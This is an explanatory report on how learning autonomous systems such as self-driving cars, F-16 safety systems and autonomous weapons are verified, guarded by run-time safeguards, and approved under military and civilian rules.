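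A proof that a self-driving car is safe depends on what the model assumes about other drivers. Suppose cars travelling in opposite directions on a two-lane road pass 2 metres apart. If the model allows an oncoming driver to swerve at any moment, no self-driving car can be proved safe. Ruling out swerves may allow the proof to succeed, but it won't cover a driver who falls asleep and swerves. Seshia and colleagues recognise this difficulty and add that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible to list everything that matters.

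They propose that engineers identify assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check while it operates. For example, the robot could measure the opponent's speed and raise an alarm if it exceeded 1 metre per second. This helps with assumptions that somebody has thought of, but Leahy and colleagues argue that engineers can't model "unknown unknowns". They also argue that a monitor can detect a car's weak brakes but can't decide whether the car should slow down or stop. Engineers would need to design and verify that response as well. An alarm may also come too late, since a robot 5 metres from an opponent running at 3 metres per second has five seconds left.

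Seshia and colleagues recommend describing the behaviour of the whole system instead of its learned parts, because this makes requirements easier to state. It is very hard to define mathematically what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but fairly easy to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object. The ACAS Xu results support this advice. A near-collision can be defined in one line, and Bak and Tran used that definition to find dangers that the checks of single responses had not revealed.

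Other requirements can't be stated as a distance. Leahy and colleagues note that people expect human decision-makers to act reasonably, but find it very difficult to write down what "reasonable" means for a machine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, gives the example of a robot that should be polite and let people pass when this is culturally appropriate. A proof can't establish that a robot is polite until someone has defined politeness precisely enough for a computer to check.

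Farrell and colleagues also describe a robot arm for removing debris from space. Researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for it and combined proofs with monitoring during operation. Tests on real hardware revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. The workshop report finds that most autonomous systems in use are reliable only within carefully limited conditions. It considers such limits a sensible engineering choice in many cases.

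As critics point out, a proof can't correct a bad model or a badly chosen requirement. But tests also depend on assumptions about the world, and a proof at least requires engineers to write theirs down. Proofs are least convincing when safety depends on how people will behave, and most convincing when the assumptions are physical limits, such as an aircraft's top speed, because engineers can measure these without guessing what an opponent intends.

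Doubt about the model also limits what a proof can establish. If the method of Peper and colleagues gives 90% confidence that a system is safe at least 95% of the time, engineers can count on safety only about 86% of the time. Even a perfect proof of safety within the model would raise this to just 90%. Raising it further would require better evidence about the environment.

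## How safeguards can limit behaviour that cannot be forecast

A neural network that learns during use may change too quickly for anyone to verify each version. Engineers can instead verify a small program that checks every action the network proposes and takes control before the situation becomes unsafe. They call this *run-time assurance*. The U.S. Department of Defense has described it as a possible alternative to exhaustive testing.

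### One cycle of a safeguard

A *primary controller*, such as a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action. A *monitor* predicts where the action would lead and checks whether the system could still recover from there. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, a simpler *backup controller* takes over.

Take the car that has to stop before it reaches a wall. It is again driving at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but now its brakes take half a second to respond. With speed *v*, braking *a* and delay *t*, the distance it needs to stop is

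*vt* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*)

which is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The monitor checks ten times per second.

1. The car is 53 metres from the wall, and the network proposes to hold its speed.
2. The monitor calculates that the car would be 51 metres away at the next check. It could still stop from there, so the monitor allows the action.
3. A tenth of a second later, the network again proposes to hold its speed. This would bring the car to 49 metres, which is too close.
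4. The monitor rejects the proposal, and the backup controller brakes. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond and 40 metres while they slow it, and stops 1 metre from the wall.

The monitor's decision depends on the proposed action as well as the car's position. At 53 metres, it would have rejected a proposal to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, because the car would then have needed 51.4 metres to stop and had only 51.0 metres available.

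This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so the bound holds for every version of the network, including one that has just learned unsafe behaviour. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the primary controller changes. They add that a safeguard should supplement confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. A car with a bad network and a good monitor would never hit the wall, but it might not reach its destination.

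### The main designs

The car uses the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s and switches between a complex controller and a simple backup. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify in advance both the backup controller and the program that decides when to switch.

Some backup controllers are too complex to certify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during use. Before the system takes a step, the backup controller proposes a complete recovery plan from where that step would lead. A monitor simulates the plan and allows the step only if the plan ends safely. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed, so an occasional bad plan does no harm. In one case study, this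 arrangement provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Simulating a recovery takes far less computation than working out the whole safe region in advance, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. Switching between the two controllers can also be abrupt, and a system near a boundary may switch back and forth rapidly.

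*Control barrier functions* intervene more gradually. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and usually require that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

so the margin can shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. If *h* is an aircraft's height above a minimum altitude and α is 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 metres per second when it is 1,000 metres above the minimum, but only at 10 when it is 100 metres above. The safeguard then picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed. This simple version assumes that the aircraft can change its rate of descent immediately. A real aircraft needs time to level off, and engineers have to allow for that when they choose *h*.

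A *shield* removes unsafe actions from a reinforcement learner's options, often during training, which makes exploration less dangerous. A shield for the merging car could rule out any gap below 15 metres. But a learner that has always had a shield may never have learned to avoid those actions by itself, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

Operating limits restrict where, how long, how often or against what a system may act. Some can be enforced with very little information. A drone that flies at no more than 20 metres per second and must land within ten minutes can't get more than 12 kilometres from its launch point in still air. It needs only a clock to enforce the time limit, so the limit still works if a jammer blocks its satellite navigation. A weapon limited to two shots a minute for ten minutes can fire at most 20 times, whatever its software has learned.

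| Safeguard | What it does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Switches to a backup controller | How the system moves, and a backup that engineers have verified |
| Black-box Simplex | Follows the last recovery plan that passed a check | How the system moves, and a safe plan to start with |
| Control barrier function | Changes the proposed action as little as possible | A formula for the safety margin, and how each action affects it |
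| Shield | Removes unsafe actions from the options | Which actions are unsafe in each state, usually from a simplified model |
| Limit on area | Turns the system back at a boundary | Its position, and how much room it needs to turn |
| Limit on duration or rate | Stops the system or makes it wait | The time, or a count of its actions |
| Limit on targets | Blocks actions against anything else | What the target is |

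### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The U.S. Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system protects unconscious, disoriented or distracted pilots without needing to predict what they will do.

Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled until its wings were level and then pulled up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a terrain map that includes a safety buffer above the ground. If the path enters the buffer, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre, then returns control once the aircraft is clear.

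In a 1995 study, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to decide how long an automatic system should wait before taking control. The researchers concluded that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

The requirements for Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt it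 or turn it off.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, as his instructor repeatedly told him to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014, perhaps because it stopped counting earlier. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. Confirming the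 98% figure would require counting both the crashes Auto GCAS prevented and those it should have prevented but didn't.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The Air Force's Test Pilot School tests experimental controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The school left this system, proven in the late 1990s, unchanged when it installed machine-learning models in 2022.

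These models had taught themselves to dogfight in a programme run by DARPA, the U.S. military's advanced research agency, using what Air & Space Forces Magazine describes as "billions" of simulations. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

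The teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could swap the algorithms on board in minutes. Approving every version separately would hardly have been practical. The Test Pilot School could allow such rapid changes because the part that protected the aircraft stayed the same.

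Safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The Debrief quotes the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, as saying that the AI also did not violate the training rules. This is encouraging, but even 21 flights without an intervention would only show, with 95% confidence, that pilots need to step in on fewer than 13% of flights, averaged over all the versions flown. Automatic safeguards may also have tripped on flights where the pilot never used the switch.

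Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual safeguard on the same aircraft. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates *h*, the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a share of

λ = *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>

where β sets how early the safeguard steps in. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have 5% of the control at a margin of 300 feet, 50% at about 70 feet, and all of it at zero.

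In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and did not cross a virtual boundary on the map, but it exceeded its 4g limit by fractions of a g because the model oversimplified how the aircraft responds to commands. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits, and the safeguard began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the lower limit. The pilot controlled only the stick, whereas a real enemy might interfere with the sensors or attack from another aircraft.

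The X-62A flew again with AI in April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts across eight flights. According to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the AI used live infrared data to steer towards an airborne target. A parallel campaign tested rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. The number of intercepts is evidence of the AI's capability, but judging how well the rules work requires knowing how often the AI would have broken a limit without them.

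### Faulty sensors and late intervention

A safeguard can act too late if its measurements or its model are wrong. If an opponent made the car's distance sensor read 5 metres too long, the car would start braking 46 metres from the wall instead of 51 and hit it at about 6 metres per second. If the road were wet and the car could brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would hit the wall at about 8.5 metres per second. An extra margin of 10 metres would cover either error but not both, and it would make the car brake earlier every time.

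Sensors can also fail in the situations that call for a safeguard. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and crashed in Michigan. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, but it did have a function that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground to pull up at 4g. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), the pilot would not have received a warning because the function relied on a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft, which can't measure height properly at extreme angles. In the dive, the aircraft was outside the altimeter's working range until impact.

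Auto GCAS might not have saved this pilot either. His satellite navigation had lost its signal, and he was realigning the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's motion. Auto GCAS is designed not to act on unreliable data, so it might not have activated. That rule is sensible because a recovery based on the wrong orientation could fly a working aircraft into the ground.

### Takeovers that an opponent provokes

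Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up. A monitor that checks ten times per second makes 36,000 checks in an hour. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, about 3.5% of one-hour flights will include a needless takeover.

An opponent can cause takeovers on purpose. If the jammer has learned to predict which channel the surveillance drone will use, it can block the drone's signal for ten seconds in a row, which sets off the drone's timer and ends the mission. The opponent has then won even though the safeguard worked as intended. The San Francisco protesters used traffic cones in much the same way to stop driverless cars.

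Unpredictable behaviour makes it harder for a jammer to send the drone home. A one-channel jammer will block the die-rolling drone for ten seconds in a row in only about one in 15,000 flights of 100 seconds each. But if the jammer can block all four channels, it can send the drone home every time.

Designers could let the drone wait longer before it turns back, but then it would also fly on for longer when its radio had really broken. Auto GCAS gives pilots a similar choice between its normal mode and a mode for low flying, which has smaller safety buffers. The smaller buffers cause fewer needless takeovers but give less protection.

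### When no fallback is safe

A backup controller needs a safe state to put the system in. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a car that stops, an aeroplane that circles and a spacecraft that enters a safe orbit. These work because hazards such as walls and mountains don't react to what the system does. But an aeroplane that circles at a safe height may be an easy target for a missile, and a robot that stops while an opponent is chasing it will be caught.

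The actions that avoid different dangers can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time. Some designs deal with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft might avoid the ground but enter the airspace. A combined safeguard can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop, and sometimes no such manoeuvre exists.

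The X-62A can hand control to a pilot who is already on board and watching, but a drone that has lost its link has nobody to take over. An operator who supervises many drones may not understand an emergency in time to respond.

### Requirements that a monitor cannot calculate

All these safeguards depend on a condition that a simple program can check, such as whether a car has room to stop, an aircraft is inside a boundary or a weapon has fired 20 times. A monitor can't calculate whether a person is a lawful target, because that can depend on whether the person is a civilian, is wounded or is trying to surrender, and no formula derives these facts from position and speed.

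Engineers could train a second neural network to judge whether a target is lawful and use it as the monitor. But the safeguard would rely on the same kind of component it was supposed to make safe, and an opponent could look for inputs that fool both networks. Two networks trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes. If each wrongly approves 1% of unlawful targets and their errors are independent, both will approve only one in 10,000 unlawful targets, but if they are always wrong about the same targets, the second network adds no protection.

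Limits on area, duration and the number of shots can still reduce the harm from a wrong judgement, for example by allowing a weapon to fire only once, within a certain square kilometre and in the next five minutes. That shot could be unlawful even within these limits, so people have to establish who is in the area before they activate the weapon, and who is there may change while it is searching.

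## How militaries and civilian regulators approve systems they cannot test exhaustively

In the United States, three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets this requirement. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't cover unarmed systems, so the surveillance drone with its four radio channels would not need this approval.

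### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take feasible countermeasures. They must also show that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator before continuing.

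The directive counts jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures as causes of failure, so a weapon that an opponent has learned to fool has failed even if every part works as designed.

There is no numerical limit on failures. According to the glossary, developers must reduce unintended engagements, such as attacks on people the commander didn't mean to target, to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Officials decide what is acceptable for each weapon. Some flexibility makes sense, since a mistaken shot in a city usually does more harm than one over open sea. But one official might accept a failure rate of 1 in 100 and another only 1 in 10,000, and demonstrating the lower rate takes about 100 times as many tests.

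After the first operational tests, the armed services must test any further change to check that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Where the Pentagon's test director requires it, they must also test each new or revised *operating state*, which the directive defines as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. If an operating state included everything a learning system remembers, testers could never test them all, because the drone's tallies alone can take about 26 billion combinations after 100 seconds. The rule is workable only if operating states are broad modes such as searching, attacking and returning to base, but learning can change what a weapon does within a mode without creating a new mode.

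The senior officials must approve a modified version again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved before. Comparing each version with the approved one is the right way to catch slow drift, such as that of the car that kept narrowing its gap. However, the directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn during use, so it is unclear whether a weapon that has changed its own parameters counts as a modified version. The directive seems to be written for changes made by engineers, since it requires tests showing that they can quickly reprogram a weapon to correct unintended behaviour.

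The directive also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, to detect changes in the weapon or its surroundings. This could catch a case like the Excalibur shells, where the weapon stayed the same but the enemy's jamming improved. In practice, monitoring may be inconsistent. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the U.S. Government Accountability Office of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show how many autonomous weapons lack monitoring.

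Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects don't need the senior officials' approval, but they still need the tests. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the tests.

The Pentagon also issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoDM 5000.101) in December 2024, and a guidebook on testing AI during development in February 2025.

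### Pressure to approve weapons faster

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also required standardised methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressing concern about a rapid update and asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing.

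The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as in force, which suggests the Pentagon had not yet published a revision.

One clause of the memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without federal knowledge and approval. Taken literally, this would rule out a weapon that learns from data an opponent can supply, because the opponent could then modify its behaviour, although the clause seems aimed mainly at AI suppliers. The memorandum also defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Tests alone can't establish this, because testers can't sample circumstances that nobody has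 thought of.

Other changes are meant to speed up approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons. The memo forbids the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

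Delay can lead to deaths. If a unit loses two soldiers a month to drones and a new defence would prevent half of those deaths, six more months of testing would result in six more deaths. The extra testing is justified only if it is likely to prevent more harm than that.

The memo's rule on sharing approvals is harder to justify for systems that learn. If one service has cleared a component in a particular configuration, others must use its paperwork to speed up their own approval. This saves effort when every copy of a component behaves alike. But two learning systems that left the factory identical may behave differently after a month in different places, even though they share a model number and an approval.

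The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. U.S. targeting doctrine revised in April says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

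Human involvement doesn't necessarily make up for weak testing. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reports. She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation in time to stop it.

### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

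Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. When a state develops or acquires one, it must determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews too. Each state reviews its own weapons. No international body checks the results, and states don't have to publish them.

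A lawyer conducting such a review relies on engineers to explain what the weapon does, and their explanation can become wrong if the weapon learns. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function, but if a system updates itself, it is not obvious when to do this. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. A weapon updated at that pace would go through 48 versions during a ten-day legal review.

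Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, makes a similar argument about certification in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Certification shows that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at a particular time. As an adaptive weapon learns in combat, its certification becomes less accurate. An enemy can also use camouflage, deception or electronic warfare to distort the data the weapon learns from.

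Areej describes a weapon that adapts to new data and then mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Responsibility could fall on the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model or the authority that certified it, and each could blame the others. Areej recommends limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to switch them off or reassess them.

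The argument is sound for certificates that describe typical performance, and Wallach argued in 2016 that constant learning made retesting impossible. The argument is weaker for limits that don't depend on what the weapon has learned. If a separate, verified device allows a weapon to fire only once, a certificate for that limit stays valid however much the targeting software changes. The limits on place and time that Areej recommends are useful for the same reason.

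A lawyer could also approve a range of changes instead of a single version. For example, the lawyer might allow a weapon to learn better routes to a target area but forbid any change to the program that recognises targets. The engineers would then have to show that learning about routes can't affect which targets the weapon attacks. They could plausibly show this if the two functions are separate programs, but it would be much harder if a single neural network performs both.

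### Reported autonomous strikes in Ukraine

Some evidence suggests that weapons in the war in Ukraine have already chosen targets without a human. Areej describes a report from 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones without a communications link. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said the drones identified and attacked targets by themselves, reportedly killing Russian soldiers.

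In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found cameras and an Nvidia chip on board but apparently no antenna that would have let an operator control it. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had been fully autonomous.

Both accounts come from people on the same side of the war, and a drone developer has a commercial reason to advertise what drones can do. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the Russian drone at the end of its flight. It doesn't show that the drone chose its target, because a drone can use cameras to navigate to a place that someone selected before launch.

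Experts don't use the word "autonomous" consistently either. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. End-to-end autonomy here means that a drone receives only a goal and then plans its route, finds a target and decides how to strike. A drone that flies a preset route and picks a target at the end would not meet this standard, but it would still count as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

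Areej notes that neither incident involved a weapon adapting to battlefield data, so the two cases show humans handing over targeting decisions but provide no evidence about how weapons that learn in combat behave. Software that directs many drones could raise the same problem on a larger scale. CSIS argues that the directive should explicitly cover any software that selects targets and commands weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. This would help prediction because testers would have to examine how the whole group behaves, which tests of a single drone can miss.

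### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. Under the position it adopted in 2021, a weapon is too unpredictable if its users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects.

The argument rests on existing law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Commanders have to make these judgements before an attack, so they need a reasonable idea of what the weapon will hit. A weapon can be reliable and still unpredictable, as the Red Cross's landmine example shows. A weapon that learns could be harder to predict than a mine, because the conditions that trigger an attack could change, as well as the victim.

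The proposal doesn't require users to predict every movement. A weapon that chose its route at random could still satisfy it if the weapon could attack only warships in an area without civilian vessels. Governments are left to argue about how much uncertainty the word "sufficiently" allows. Unpredictability alone can't be the whole case against these weapons, because human soldiers are hard to predict too. But a court can punish a soldier and not a weapon, and the same fault can appear in many identical weapons at once.

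Governments that oppose new binding rules generally reply that existing law already applies and that each state can review its own weapons. In 2023, the United States and several allies submitted draft articles to the UN talks that combined national legal reviews with operating limits, such as those on a weapon's targets, area and duration. The White House memorandum also claims that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. If so, a ban could exclude a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people do. For example, it would be hard to justify banning a weapon that hits the wrong target 2% of the time if the alternative does so 5% of the time. However, it may be impossible to measure the weapon's error rate before an opponent starts trying to raise it.

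National review also leaves the decision to the government that wants the weapon. A treaty would not completely solve this problem, because foreign inspectors could rarely examine secret software, and a government could change the software after they left. But it would give all governments the same standard and make it easier to hold a state responsible after an attack.

The two sides disagree over a treaty, but their positions on limits to area, duration and targets overlap. The Red Cross recommends such limits for weapons it wouldn't ban, and Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to stay within the time and area their commander intends.

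States have held talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of binding rules, while the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed.

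The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the conference, the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument without settling its legal status.

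### Civilian rules on learning after approval

Civilian regulators have more experience with products that change after approval, and they have chosen different solutions.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, so it offers no route to approval for a model that keeps learning in flight. This restriction gives up the benefits of adaptation, but the loss is smaller for civilian aircraft than for a drone facing a jammer, because weather and terrain do not change in response to what an aircraft does.

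The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan*. In its guidance on AI software, the FDA asks for three things:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks

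A manufacturer that follows an approved plan doesn't need to apply again for each change, and a plan can include updates that software makes automatically.

For a program that looks for a heart-rhythm disorder in electrical recordings, a plan could let the manufacturer retrain it on new patients' recordings, provided that each version still detects at least 95% of cases in a separate test set. A version meant to detect a different disorder would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

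Frequent updates make such a check less reliable. Suppose an update that falls slightly short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the software produces 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. A plan for frequent automatic updates therefore needs a stricter threshold, more test data or a limit on the number of attempts. Reusing the same test data also causes a problem, because developers may gradually tune the program to it.

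The EU AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to pass a conformity assessment, and to pass a new one after any substantial modification. Changes made by a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will become its future training data. The Act's cybersecurity requirements separately cover opponents who supply misleading data.

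These rules were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it won't govern autonomous weapons.

General-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information from the companies that provide these models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules.

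### Which predictions the rules require

These rules mostly require frequency forecasts, bounds or both. None of them requires a sequence forecast, so Pentagon officials don't have to know which way a weapon will turn, and the FDA doesn't have to know which patient a program will misdiagnose.

| Requirement | Kind of prediction | Can available methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: few unintended engagements against adaptive adversaries | Frequency forecast | Only for tactics that testers can specify or recreate |
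| Directive 3000.09: finish within a set time and area, or stop | Bound | Yes, if the weapon can reliably measure time and position |
| Red Cross: users can sufficiently predict the effects | Bound, frequency forecast or both | More easily in empty areas than in cities |
| European aviation guidance: the model stays frozen | Bound on changes | Yes |
| FDA: each new version meets an accuracy target | Frequency forecast | Usually, with enough fresh and representative data |
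| EU AI Act: changes stay within those documented in advance | Bound on changes | Yes for a few simple parameters, rarely for all the weights of a large network |

The requirement in the first row is the hardest to meet. If officials decided that one unintended engagement in 1,000 attacks was acceptable, testers would need about 3,000 test attacks without an unintended engagement to show with 95% confidence that a weapon met the standard. They would need another 3,000 for each version that behaved differently, and the opponents in the tests would have to behave like real ones. The FDA's requirement has the same mathematical form but is much easier to meet, because heart disorders don't adapt to avoid detection.

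Approvals could rely on a bound enforced by a verified safeguard for as long as the safeguard and its assumptions hold, but a frequency forecast should expire when the weapon or the enemy's tactics change. The September memo on counter-drone weapons already allows time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. For a weapon that learns, the time limit would have to depend on how fast the weapon can change, and a fixed period of several months could be far too long.
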